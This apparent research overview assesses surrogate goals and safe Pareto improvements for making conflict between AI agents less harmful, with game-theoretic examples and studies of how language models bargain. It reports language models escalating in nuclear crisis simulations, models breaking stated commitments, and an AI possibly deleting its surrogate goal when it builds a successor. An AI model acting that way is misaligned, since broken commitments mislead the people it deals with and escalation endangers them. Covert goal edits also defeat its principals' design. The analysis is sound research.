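# How much priority surrogate goals deserve in work on AI conflict and suffering risks

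## Surrogate goals and the question of their priority

A surrogate goal is a goal added to an AI agent so that threats target it instead of the agent's original goals. The agent takes threats against the surrogate as seriously as threats against its original goals, and concedes to them as often. But if a threatener carries out a threat against the surrogate, the agent's principal (the person, organisation or earlier AI on whose behalf it acts) loses nothing.

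Researchers proposed surrogate goals to make conflict between advanced AI systems less destructive, and in particular to prevent conflict that causes vast suffering. Much of the work has come from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which studies how to prevent catastrophic conflict between powerful AIs. How much further effort the idea deserves depends partly on how it works and partly on whether AIs would adopt it on their own.

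### Conflict, threats and suffering risks

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) uses the term "cooperation failure" for destructive conflict, coercion and other interactions that leave the parties worse off than they needed to be. Clifton expects powerful AI to change such interactions. Losses may grow as the parties become more capable, and AI systems may be able to make binding commitments, modify themselves and model one another in ways that people cannot.

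Capable agents may fight even though fighting wastes resources. Clifton draws on the political scientist James Fearon, who in 1995 defended three explanations for war between rational states: the sides cannot bind themselves to a settlement, each has private information and a reason to misrepresent it, or they cannot divide the thing they are fighting over. AIs might ease the first problem with credible commitments, which bind their future behaviour in ways other parties can check. But commitments can also start conflicts. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource before either can verify what the other has done. The demands add up to 120%, and neither successor can back down.

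A threat is an announcement that the threatener will do something harmful, which it would otherwise have no interest in doing, unless the target gives something up. An executed threat is one that the threatener carries out because the target did not concede. Both sides usually lose, because the target suffers the harm and the threatener uses resources to cause it.

*Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) uses a small model to show how threats can end up being carried out between rational agents. The target loses an amount R if it concedes, and a larger amount T if the threatener carries out the threat. The threatener knows whether it would benefit from carrying out the threat, for example by protecting its reputation. The target can only estimate how likely this is, and concedes when R is smaller than that probability times T. If R is 5, T is 10 and the target estimates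 the probability at 40%, it expects to lose 4 by refusing and 5 by conceding, so it refuses. If its estimate is right, the threat is then carried out 40% of the time.

The worst executed threats are a possible source of suffering risks (s-risks), which are risks of a future containing suffering on an astronomical scale. In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, DiGiovanni distinguishes incidental s-risks, where suffering is a by-product of a large project such as detailed simulations of evolution, natural s-risks, which no agent brings about, and agential s-risks, such as executed threats, where an agent causes harm on purpose. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, explains how executed threats could become so bad. An AI that holds a full representation of human values also holds the information needed to work out the worst possible outcome by those values, and that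 outcome is the most effective threat against it. Many conflicts between AIs would not be s-risks, because a war could instead kill everyone quickly, which would be a different kind of catastrophe.

### Burning money instead of buying advertisements

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) illustrates surrogate goals with a business dispute. Bob has handed some of his decisions to an AI agent. Alice wants Bob out of the local market and could threaten to spend $100 on negative advertisements about his business unless he leaves. But Bob has told his agent to care just as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can therefore threaten to burn the money instead and expect the same effect on the agent.

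The table applies Clifton's payoffs for a threat game with this structure to Bob and Alice. In the table, the burning costs Alice 1.9 units, slightly less than the 2 units the advertisements cost her, as if she had to burn only $95.

| What happens | Bob | Bob's agent, by the goals Bob gave it | Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alice threatens advertisements, the agent concedes | −5 | −5 | 5 |
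| Alice threatens advertisements, the agent refuses, Alice runs them | −10 | −10 | −2 |
| Alice threatens to burn money, the agent concedes | −5 | −5 | 5 |
| Alice threatens to burn money, the agent refuses, Alice burns it | 0 | −10 | −1.9 |

If the agent concedes, Bob leaves the market and loses 5 and Alice gains 5, whichever threat she used. The surrogate goal does not save Bob's business in this case. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out her threat, the losses depend on which threat she made. With the advertisements, Bob loses 10 and Alice loses 2. With the burning, Alice loses 1.9 and Bob loses nothing, although his agent counts it as a loss of 10.

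So the surrogate goal helps Bob only when Alice carries out a threat. Suppose she always does so when the agent refuses, and let q be the probability that it refuses. Bob then expects to lose 5 + 5q when Alice threatens advertisements and 5 − 5q when she threatens to burn money, a gain of 10q. At q = 0.1 his expected loss falls from 5.5 to 4.5, and at q = 0 he gains nothing. Baumann derives a general formula in which the gain is the product of the probability that the threatener carries out the threat, the harm T, and the probability that the threatener prefers the surrogate as a target.

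This works only if the agent minds the burning. If it were indifferent, it would ignore a threat to burn money, and Alice would go back to the advertisements. Bob could instead commit his agent never to give in to threats, but that would leave Alice worse off than before. Oesterheld and colleagues count not harming the other player as an advantage of surrogate goals. Surrogate goals also spare Bob from judging how strong Alice's position is, which he would have to do if he offered her a fixed sum not to threaten him.

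### How closely the surrogate has to match

Threatener-neutrality is the requirement that a surrogate goal make threatening neither more nor less attractive than before. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann argues for this requirement because a change in either direction could cause harm. A threatener-hostile change leaves threateners worse off, so they may want to punish it to discourage such moves. Any punishment meant to deter the change would have to harm the target's original goals, since those are all the target cares about while it is still deciding. A threatener-friendly change makes extortion more rewarding and helps threateners gain resources.

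Changing circumstances can make it more or less attractive to threaten an agent that has a surrogate goal. Baumann's example of such a goal is preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across, an object so rare that the goal hardly ever interferes with anything else the agent wants. Advances in mining could make these spheres easy to produce, and competing uses of platinum could make them hard to produce. Burning money is a better match for Bob's case, because Alice can burn whatever sum the advertisements would have cost her.

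Concession equivalence requires the target to be as likely to concede to a threat against the surrogate as to an equally credible threat against the original goal. DiGiovanni adds a cost ratio, α, which is the threatener's cost of executing the original threat divided by its cost of executing the surrogate threat to which the target responds equally. In the table, α is 2 divided by 1.9, or about 1.05. An agent can satisfy concession equivalence by responding to surrogate threats in the right way, without broadly changing its preferences.

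The ratio is slightly above 1 because at exactly 1, as Oesterheld and colleagues point out, Alice would be indifferent between the two threats and might still threaten the advertisements. A small discount on burning money gives her a reason to threaten that instead, but it also departs slightly from threatener-neutrality. With the payoffs above, Alice profits from threatening advertisements if the agent refuses less than 71.4% of the time, and from threatening to burn money if it refuses less than 72.5% of the time. Bob could avoid the discount by making his agent somewhat less willing to concede to the original threat. But Alice might overlook the surrogate goal out of incompetence, and the agent would then refuse more often when the harm to Bob is real.

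How large the discount must be depends on what the two sides know about each other. Baumann notes in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that an infinitesimal concession would be enough if neither side had private information. But the threatener may know things the target does not about how hard each threat is to carry out, so it may find the surrogate harder to threaten than the original goal even when the target expects the opposite. A bigger discount deflects more threats but weakens the target's bargaining position.

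The 2019 model quantifies this trade-off. It assumes that the threatener's payoffs from executing the two threats are normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. With no average discount, the surrogate attracts half of the threats. An average discount of 1 raises the share to 76% and the expected bargaining loss to about 2.1 times its starting level. A discount of 2 raises the share to 92% and the loss to about 3.6 times its starting level. Baumann chose the distributions for convenience, so the figures show only the general pattern. For some values of T and the other parameters, no discount makes a surrogate goal worthwhile, but if T is large enough, the protection can still outweigh the bargaining loss.

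Alice also has to believe that Bob's agent minds the burning. Baumann sees a tension here, because observers learn what an agent values largely by watching what it spends resources on, but a good surrogate goal should use none of the agent's resources when no one is making threats. Designers might avoid this problem by building AI systems whose goals everyone can inspect.

### The wider class and the origin of the idea

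Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement (SPI), a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. Another kind is simulated war, in which the agents make the same demands as before but honour the result of a simulation if bargaining fails. This is an example of what DiGiovanni calls renegotiation. In Clifton's version, two countries dispute a territory worth d. They agree that the first would win a war with probability p, and each would lose c by fighting. If a trusted simulator draws the winner instead, their expected payoffs rise from pd − c and (1 − p)d − c to pd and (1 − p)d.

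The idea of changing one's preferences to get a better outcome for everyone is older than the work on AI. Clifton traces it to Raub, who in 1990 applied "preference adaptation" to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in 2016, according to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 post on deflecting threats and credited Oesterheld with the idea.

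Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea, in which an AI has the utility function U = V + W. V stands for human values, and W gives an enormous penalty to some meaningless event, such as a particular string of characters appearing on a piece of paper. Anyone extorting the AI would then threaten to produce the paper. This would also help if a hardware fault reversed the AI's goals, since the AI would fill the universe with such papers rather than with the worst outcome under V. Yudkowsky thought the patch would fail because the AI could see that only its own aversion made the event likely, which would give it a reason to delete W when it built a successor. Baumann agreed that this incentive exists but thought the agent could overcome it by committing to keep its new goals, for instance by caring about them for their own sake.

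*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the formal theory. In its main example, two countries each appoint a representative to decide whether to claim a desert that contains oil. If both representatives send an army, a devastating war follows. The countries can agree to tell their representatives to leave the armies at home and to treat a clash between two unarmed claims as if it were as bad as the war. The new game has the same structure as the old one, so the representatives should play it the same way, with a harmless clash wherever they would have gone to war. Neither country has to estimate how likely war was. The result assumes that the representatives never choose an option that is worse whatever the other side does, and that they play games of identical structure identically. The 2026 work with Bob and Alice extended the idea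 to agents built on language models.

### What priority means

Giving a line of research priority means spending time and money on it ahead of other things. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, bases priority on three factors. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the problem. Solvability, or tractability, is the fraction of the problem that doubling the effort would solve. Neglectedness depends on how much effort already goes into the problem. With suitable units, the product of the three is the good that one extra person or dollar does.

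For surrogate goals, scale means the expected harm from threats that AIs would carry out against one another. The weight given to that harm depends partly on moral views. DiGiovanni notes that several of these views put preventing intense suffering first, while others, such as classical utilitarianism, can put a flourishing future ahead of it if s-risks are improbable enough.

Neglectedness matters because the first people to work on a problem tend to take the best opportunities. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* suggests that if two problems are similar in scale and one receives ten times the resources, progress on that one will be roughly ten times harder. The same questions can help compare projects within a field, such as surrogate goals and other work on AI conflict. The organisation cautions that narrowly defined problems tend to score better than broad ones.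 This favours a single technique over a whole field. It also cautions that neglect is a good sign only if others have passed the problem over for bad reasons, since they may have looked at it and found little to do.

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with work on an idea and what would have happened without it. 80,000 Hours asks how likely it is that someone else would step in, which in this case could be an AI. DiGiovanni, who argues for more work on SPIs, expects that AIs will probably use them by default. The argument for working on them now rests largely on the danger of lock-out, an early decision by people or AIs that removes either the option or the incentive to use SPIs later.

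Suppose, for illustration, that surrogate goals would remove a tenth of the expected harm from AI conflict if AIs used them, and that research raised the chance that AIs would use them from 85% to 86%. The research would then remove one thousandth of the expected harm. That could still be a lot if the harm is large enough, but it should be compared with what the same researchers could have achieved by working on something else.

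## How much of the expected harm from AI conflict they could remove

### An expected-value model

The illustration in which research removed one thousandth of the expected harm rested on two round numbers. Splitting them into more factors makes it easier to see where people disagree:

benefit = E × s × h × q × d − b

The table defines the factors. All its values are illustrative. The last column gives the benefit when one factor moves across its range while the others stay at their central values.

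| Factor | Meaning | Central value | Range | Benefit across the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | Expected harm from AI conflict by default | 100 | 10 to 1,000 | 0.022 to 2.16 |
| s | Share of E due to executed threats that a surrogate goal could redirect | 0.4 | 0.05 to 0.9 | 0.027 to 0.486 |
| h | Share of that harm removed | 0.9 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.12 to 0.24 |
| q | Chance that the conditions for the idea hold, for instance that cheaper conflict does not make agents bargain harder | 0.3 | 0.05 to 0.8 | 0.036 to 0.576 |
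| d | Rise in the chance of adoption caused by the work | 0.02 | 0.001 to 0.1 | 0.011 to 1.08 |
| b | Expected harm that the work adds through side effects | 0 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.216 to −0.284 |

At the central values, the benefit is 100 × 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.216. Since E is 100, that is 0.216% of the expected harm. The product s × h × q is 0.108, so surrogate goals would remove about a tenth of the harm if AIs were certain to use them. The work's estimated benefit is much smaller because the work raises the chance of adoption by only two percentage points.

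Doubling any of the first five factors doubles the benefit, so the important factors are the ones that could plausibly be far from their central values. Uncertainty about h matters less, since even a perfect surrogate would raise the benefit only to 0.24. Among the shares and probabilities, d has the widest range, and it is close to zero if AIs would adopt surrogate goals anyway. E matters when comparing surrogate goals with work on a different problem, such as pandemics, but it cancels out in a comparison with another project aimed at the same conflicts.

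The last factor, b, can change the sign of the answer. A 1% chance that the work raises the expected harm by a fifth makes b equal to 0.2, which cancels nearly all of the benefit.

### Why capable AIs might still fight

The expected harm from AI conflict depends first on whether several powerful AIs with different goals will exist at the same time. If a single AI came to control everything, it would have no rival on Earth to fight. Several AIs would still have a strong reason to settle their disputes.

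In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton considers why artificial general intelligences (AIs that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people) might fail to settle. Clifton adds miscoordination to Fearon's explanations for war, which include private information and commitment problems.

An example shows how private information can lead to war. A and B dispute a resource worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. B is either strong, with a 60% chance of winning, or weak, with a 20% chance, and only B knows which. A strong B expects 50 from war and a weak B expects 10, so each will accept no less than that amount. If A demands 50, B always accepts. If A demands 90, a weak B accepts, but a strong B fights and A expects only 30. When A thinks both types are equally likely, it expects 60 on average from demanding 90, compared with 50 from the smaller demand. A therefore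 demands 90, and half the time the result is a war that both sides would have avoided if A had known B's strength.

B could try to prove its strength, but the proof might expose a weakness or a secret technology. Clifton suggests that AIs could let copies of themselves inspect one another and report back only the facts needed for a bargain. In theory, if agents can disclose information on condition of a binding agreement, they always have a peaceful equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies that no agent gains by abandoning alone.

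Commitment problems can cause a war even when there are no secrets. If B is about to become much stronger, A may attack now because B cannot bind itself to be lenient later. Similarly, if two countries agree to draw lots for a holy site they cannot divide, the loser has no reason to honour the result unless something binds them to it.

Miscoordination, such as two AIs each demanding 60%, is harder to remove because binding commitments can themselves cause it. Suppose each AI must lock in a demand of 60% or 40%, and that two high demands lead to a conflict that leaves each with the equivalent of 10%. Let r be the probability one AI assigns to its rival demanding 40%. The AI expects 60r + 10(1 − r) from the high demand and 40 from the low one, so the high demand looks better whenever r is above 0.6. If both AIs put r at 0.7, each expects 45% from the high demand, so both demand 60% and end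 up with 10%.

Faster verification of each other's demands would not necessarily help, because an AI may prefer not to learn what its rival has demanded. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes a period before bargaining when each AI decides what to commit to and what to learn about the other's commitments. An AI might close its information channels to show its rival that an early, aggressive commitment cannot influence it, and the rival might do the same. Although the model assumes fully credible commitments and no private information about strength or resolve, the AIs can still end up locked into incompatible demands, one for 50% and the other for 70%.

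Some agents might also not find conflict very bad. Clifton describes pure spite, in which an agent acts as if to minimise another's utility, and unforgivingness, in which it would rather punish its counterpart indefinitely than accept a settlement it did not want. Clifton thinks the extreme forms are unlikely. But milder forms also shrink the range of settlements that an agent prefers to fighting, and training could produce them. If developers select the agents that score best relative to their opponents, an agent can gain as much by harming an opponent as by doing better itself.

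### Arguments that advanced AIs would keep the peace

One common argument is that war between sufficiently intelligent agents would be a mistake, because they could estimate each side's chance of winning, divide the resources in that proportion and avoid the losses from fighting.

DiGiovanni's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* replies that a strategy can be the best one given what an agent knows and still turn out badly for everyone. Dividing resources by the odds of victory is only one of many deals that beat a war. If fighting does enough damage to both sides, even a deal that gives one side everything leaves both better off than war, and each side can truthfully point this out in its own favor. The AIs then agree that they should avoid war but disagree about which deal to accept, and greater intelligence does not obviously settle that.

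A second argument relies on AIs having abilities that people lack, such as opening their code to inspection or jointly building a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. Clifton gives three reasons why this might not be enough. Early in the development of advanced AI, an AI that stopped to make itself more transparent might fall behind its rivals. AIs might also become able to start destructive conflicts before they can redesign themselves or understand an opponent's inner workings. And for very complex agents, finding out how willing they are to fight might take simulations that need too much computing power to run. Making commitments a little more credible could also do harm, by encouraging agents to commit to carrying out threats.

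Another proposal is for each AI to commit to a fair demand and to resist unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. This works if nearly everyone does it, but an AI that expects many others to give way to a fixed demand has a reason to make a large one without looking at its rival's policy. To soften disagreements about fairness, Yudkowsky suggested that each side start from the split it considers fair and list fallback deals, each worse for both players than the last, such as payoffs of 100 and 100, then 98 and 99, then 96 and 98. The two lists should meet at a deal that is wasteful but better than fighting, and neither side gains by adopting a greedier idea of fairness. DiGiovanni objects that an AI might refuse to take part for fear that a rival with less to lose from disagreement would demand more, a worry that also applies to surrogate goals.

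DiGiovanni's *Taboo “equilibrium”* explains why Bob might not read Alice's commitment before making his own. Alice can instruct her bargaining program to demand more if Bob read it first, since reading it suggests that he means to adapt to it. Bob then has to choose between a safe but worse deal and a gamble on a better one. He has the same problem if he writes a program that lowers its demands whenever they clash with Alice's, because she can instruct hers to demand more from programs of that kind.

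The two might still coordinate if they reasoned so similarly that each could treat its own choice as evidence of the other's. DiGiovanni doubts they would be that similar. Two agents can accept the same theory of rational choice and still differ in how they model the situation, which evidence they notice and what approximations they use. An AI could study its rival's past bargains, but these may not be a good enough guide, because the stakes were probably lower and the rival may have changed its views since.

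These replies show that capable AIs could fight, but not how likely they are to do so. DiGiovanni expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall, partly because a wider range of counterparts will accept a fair demand than an aggressive one. On that view, E is mostly a small probability multiplied by a very large harm, and the probability can only be estimated by judgement.

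Clifton's first two reasons also suggest that E and q may not be independent, although the model multiplies them as if they were. Hurried early conflicts may be both the most dangerous and the ones in which AIs are least able to use surrogate goals. Suppose two futures are equally likely: a calm one in which E is 20 and q is 0.5, and a hurried one in which E is 180 and q is 0.1. E and q still average 100 and 0.3, which multiply to 30, but the average of the two products is only 14, so the benefit falls from 0.216 to about 0.10.

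### How current language models escalate and bargain

Several groups have put language models into simulated crises. The most elaborate study, Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Over 329 turns, no model chose any of the eight options that conceded something. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions for which Payne could observe a response.

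All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the simulation occasionally replaced a player's action with a more aggressive one. Behaviour depended heavily on the scenario. On a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, GPT-5.2's median peak escalation was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in games with a deadline. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other details of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

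Models look less aggressive when they answer separate questions. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, varied the country and the framing, and asked every resulting question five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM) of their answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and no model recommended nuclear use in more than 1.9% of its answers. The answers were also unstable, with all five runs agreeing on only 43% of the escalation questions.

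In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) used a much simpler game. Agents repeatedly chose between attacking and doing nothing, and the first attack ended the game. Chupilkin ran 320 games, 80 for each version of the rules.

| Version of the game | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length, no messages | 65% |
| Three agents | 81.3% |
| Two agents that know there are ten rounds | 100% |
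| Two agents that can send messages | 42.5% |

The instructions ranked attacking a passive opponent as the best possible outcome, so a high rate of attacks is not surprising. The differences between versions are more informative, especially the drop in attacks when agents could exchange messages, even though the messages were not binding. Chupilkin warns against applying the results directly to states. They are no easier to apply to future AIs, which may have other goals and would not receive their payoffs from a prompt.

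Conflict looks milder in ordinary bargaining. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people with language models and purpose-built statistical agents in the same trading games. The language models made cautious, generous offers, which other language models usually accepted. People's offers followed norms of fairness but were rejected more often, and the two groups had similar total gains.

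Agreement was less reliable in *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026), where 750 of 1,080 negotiations succeeded. Pairs with fairness-oriented objectives generally did better than pairs in which both agents had aggressive ones. In one failed negotiation that the study describes in detail, the agents' demands moved further apart as they argued. This resembles the clash of two 60% demands, except that either agent could still have backed down.

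Some of these results may reflect poor strategy more than a settled attitude to conflict. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that models could work out what the other side wanted but did not reliably use this to get a better deal. The opening offers largely determined the final agreements. Oesterheld and colleagues saw similarly crude responses to threats. In preliminary tests, some models seemed never to give in, while even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The team had to rewrite the prompts before it could test surrogate goals.

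Present models also often break their commitments. *When Agents Lie* (2026) measured how often models broke stated commitments over ten rounds of various games. The Llama model broke about 10% of them in a game about overusing a shared resource and 88% in a game about contributing to a common fund. The Claude model broke about 20% in the common-fund game and 62% in one where someone has to volunteer. These models differ from AIs that can verifiably bind themselves, which are the kind that can get stuck with incompatible demands. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about E in either direction, but they make it harder to assume that skill at other tasks brings skill at avoiding conflict.

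### Which harms a surrogate goal can redirect

The factor s is smaller than the share of harm due to conflict in general because, as the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has pointed out, the technique works only on harm that an attacker does because the target dislikes it, not on harm that comes from the attacker getting something it wants for itself. Suppose bandits threaten to shoot a caravan's crew unless the crew hands over its goods. If the crew has credibly committed to treating toy guns as seriously as real ones, the bandits can use toy guns, and no one dies if the crew refuses. But a surrogate goal cannot redirect the robbery itself, because the bandits want the goods.

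| Kind of harm | What the attacker wants | Can a surrogate goal redirect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | The goods | No |
| Extortion | A concession | Yes, for the harm that follows a refusal |
| Spite | The target's loss | Only if frustrating the agent's new goal satisfies the attacker |
| Escalation | To show resolve, punish or disable the opponent | Only for steps whose purpose is to hurt |
| War over resources | The resource | No |

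Spite seems at first to pass Shah's test, since a spiteful agent acts only because its victim dislikes the result, but whether a surrogate goal helps depends on who the intended victim is. An attacker that wants to frustrate whatever goals the AI agent has may spend some of its effort on the surrogate, but a harmless surrogate will not satisfy one that wants the agent's principal to suffer. A spiteful attacker also has no reason to spare the original goal when the surrogate exactly matches it, because it can attack both. Yudkowsky's penalty for a meaningless event would work better here, because it is so large that an attacker minimising the AI's utility would concentrate on that event.

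Escalation has several motives. A strike on a city to punish a refusal could be redirected at a surrogate, but a strike on missile silos could not, because its purpose is to destroy the missiles. Surrogates are also poorly suited to accidents. When the simulation in Payne's study raised GPT-5.2's choice to all-out war, no one had decided to carry out that threat. A surrogate would have helped only if the weapons were already aimed at it.

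In a war over resources, most of the destruction comes from trying to seize or hold something, and each side would fight the same way even if the other did not mind the damage. A surrogate goal could not redirect that destruction. A simulated war could still replace the real one, so safe Pareto improvements as a whole cover more of the harm than surrogate goals do. For the two AIs that each demand 60%, a surrogate goal could redirect the harm if each has committed to punishing a refusal by destroying something the other values, but not if they simply fight for the resource.

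Executed threats could still cause a large share of the harm even if they were a small share of conflicts. An AI fighting over resources has no reason to cause more suffering than victory requires, while one making a threat has reason to threaten the worst outcome it can make credible. Suppose that 90 out of 100 conflicts are wars over resources that cause 1 unit of harm each, and the other 10 involve executed threats that cause 6 units each. The threats then account for 60 of the 150 units of harm, which gives the central value of 0.4 for s.

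There appears to be no published estimate of the share of suffering risk that comes from conflict, let alone from threats that a surrogate goal could redirect. The nearest figures come from *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, which asked researchers to divide the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI among five scenarios. An existential catastrophe kills humanity or permanently destroys its potential. It need not involve vast suffering, so those figures cannot be used as estimates of s.

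### How moral views change the calculation

Both E and s depend on what counts as harm. On a suffering-focused view, a war that killed everyone quickly would add little to E compared with a threat that was carried out and caused vast suffering. Classical utilitarians would count both the suffering and the happiness that the war prevented. Someone concerned mainly with people alive now would count their deaths and pain but give little weight to the lost future.

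To see how far this can move s, suppose there is a 4% chance of a war over resources that quickly kills everyone and a 0.1% chance that threats are carried out and cause vast suffering. Someone with a suffering-focused view might give the war a badness of 1 and the threats a badness of 1,000. The expected harms are then 0.04 and 1, so threats make up 96% of the total. Someone who cares a great deal about the lost future might give the war a badness of 100 and the threats 200. The expected harms are then 4 and 0.2, so threats make up about 5%.

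The two people agree about every probability, but the second has much less reason to choose surrogate goals over other work on AI conflict, such as preventing wars over resources. They might also disagree about whether artificial minds can suffer. An AI that carried out a threat by creating and tormenting such minds could cause enormous harm if they can suffer, but almost none if they can't.

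## Whether cheaper conflict would make agents bargain harder

Surrogate goals make conflict less harmful to principals, but they work as intended only if agents bargain as though conflict were as harmful as before. Vojta Kovarik, who examined the idea with funding from CLR, doubts that agents and their principals would continue to do so. Anyone who knows that a failed negotiation will do little damage has a reason to demand more or concede less. Threateners might make threats they would otherwise have considered too risky, and targets might refuse threats they would otherwise have taken seriously. If conflicts became frequent enough, the harm from the extra ones would cancel the benefit of making each one milder.

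### What the guarantee takes for granted

Oesterheld and Conitzer's result assumes that representatives play games with the same structure in the same way. Kovarik points out that, under this assumption, an agent's policy does not depend on whether its counterpart agrees to a particular SPI, but it may still depend on whether SPIs exist at all. The guarantee would hold in full only if principals and agents acted, outside the game itself, as if nobody had ever thought of SPIs.

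Kovarik illustrates this with a story in which several principals have already sent out representatives they can no longer influence. A fairy nobody had heard of then offers the principals a contract that replaces some of the bad outcomes with better ones. They can safely sign because none of them chose a representative with the fairy in mind. Real principals, however, may know about SPIs for years before their AIs bargain over anything important.

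Knowing this, a principal might make its AI more aggressive and hide the modification. Another might adopt an SPI in good faith and later come to prefer the agents that get the best deals, without noticing that these are the most stubborn ones. Random variation alone could make agents more stubborn, if stubborn agents earn more and principals copy whatever earns more.

### The caravan and the bandits

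Kovarik works through the problem using an example in which bandits can ambush a merchant's caravan carrying goods worth a profit of 10. Each side spends 1 on food, but the bandits spend nothing if they leave the caravan alone and forage. If they ambush the caravan and it gives in, the commotion destroys goods worth 2 and the two sides split the remaining 8, so each ends up with 3 after paying for food. If the caravan resists, the fight destroys all the goods and injures both sides, and each ends up with −2.

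The game has an equilibrium in which the bandits ambush the caravan and the caravan gives in. It also has equilibria in which the bandits stay away because the caravan would resist at least 60% of the time, but Kovarik treats the ambush as the normal outcome.

Under the SPI, the bandits come unarmed and the caravan responds as if they were armed. If the caravan gives in, no goods are lost and each side gets 4. If it resists, it keeps everything and gets 9, while the bandits, who have paid for their food, get −1. The caravan's payoff comes first in the table.

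| Merchant's instruction to the caravan | Bandits come armed | Bandits come unarmed under the SPI |
|---|---|---|
| Give in | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Resist | −2, −2 | 9, −1 |

Both sides do better in the right-hand column whichever instruction the caravan has, so the change is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI). But the merchant writes the instruction, and may know about the SPI when writing it.

The bandits do better by coming unarmed whatever the merchant does. They get 4 instead of 3 if the merchant gives in, and −1 instead of −2 if the merchant resists. The merchant can work this out and so compares only the payoffs in the right-hand column, which are 9 for resisting and 4 for giving in. In the only equilibrium, therefore, the merchant resists and the bandits use the SPI. The bandits end up with −1, although they had 3 without the SPI. This is still better than the −2 they would get if they came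 armed and the merchant resisted, but the merchant resists only because they come unarmed.

Bandits who foresee this may refuse the SPI. If they can visibly commit to coming armed before the merchant writes the instruction, the merchant's best reply is to give in, and both sides get 3 as before. The SPI then doesn't make anyone bargain harder, but it doesn't benefit anyone either.

Resistance can spread even if no merchant reasons this way. Let u be the share of bandits who come unarmed. A caravan that resists earns 9u − 2(1 − u) on average, and one that gives in earns 4u + 3(1 − u), so resisting earns more once u is above one half. Bandits always earn more by coming unarmed. If successful strategies become more common, u therefore rises past one half and caravans come to resist.

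Repeated dealings between the same two parties can restrain the merchant. The bandits can promise to use the SPI for as long as the caravan gives in and to bring real weapons if it ever resists. A merchant who breaks the arrangement gains 5 once, and then loses 1 each time the bandits come armed and the caravan gives in. If the merchant values later gains as much as earlier ones, the punishment has to last more than five rounds to deter him. If the two sides care only about their long-run average payoffs, the outcome in which each gets 4 can be an equilibrium, but it is one of many.

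Kovarik also considers what happens when either side can walk away. The bandits can become farmers, which gives them 1 and the caravan 9. If the bandits expect resistance, they prefer farming to getting −1, so the SPI ends banditry.

The result is worse if the bandits are replaced by rangers who keep the forest clear of monsters and demand a share of the goods in return. Without rangers, the route is worth −1 to the merchant, who would rather stay at home and get 0. Before the SPI, one equilibrium has the rangers collecting their share and each side getting 3. The SPI tempts the merchant to resist, so the rangers prefer to leave, and then the merchant stays at home. The merchant gets 0 and the rangers get 1. Both could also have stayed away before the SPI, but the SPI removes the equilibrium in which they did better.

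### Fixing the agent's incentives before it bargains

Oesterheld replied that proponents of surrogate goals already knew about this condition and that it is often easier to meet than Kovarik suggested. Oesterheld accepted that a problem would arise if people planned to give an AI a surrogate goal in 20 years and trained it differently in the meantime because of that plan. But an agent that immediately modifies itself makes all its later decisions with the new goal in place. It cares about threats against the surrogate and has no reason to treat them as less harmful. An isolated interaction can also be safe, because the parties may have made no earlier decisions with the SPI in mind.

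In Oesterheld's example, two parties send lawyers to negotiate under an SPI. Each party signs a contract to pay its lawyer according to the payoffs of the modified game, and promises not to pay anything else. In the caravan case, the merchant pays a lawyer who resists unarmed bandits as if the result were −2, even though the merchant actually gets 9. Even if the lawyer knows that nobody can get hurt and the merchant begs the lawyer to hold out, the lawyer would lose money by agreeing.

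The merchant can still choose which lawyer to hire. Oesterheld thought people would often use their regular lawyer and would find it hard to tell how aggressive lawyers are. Kovarik suspected that people are better at picking aggressive lawyers than they realise, but agreed that the lawyer arrangement might work in some cases. The more unusual the negotiation, the less likely earlier selection is to have favored lawyers who would exploit the SPI.

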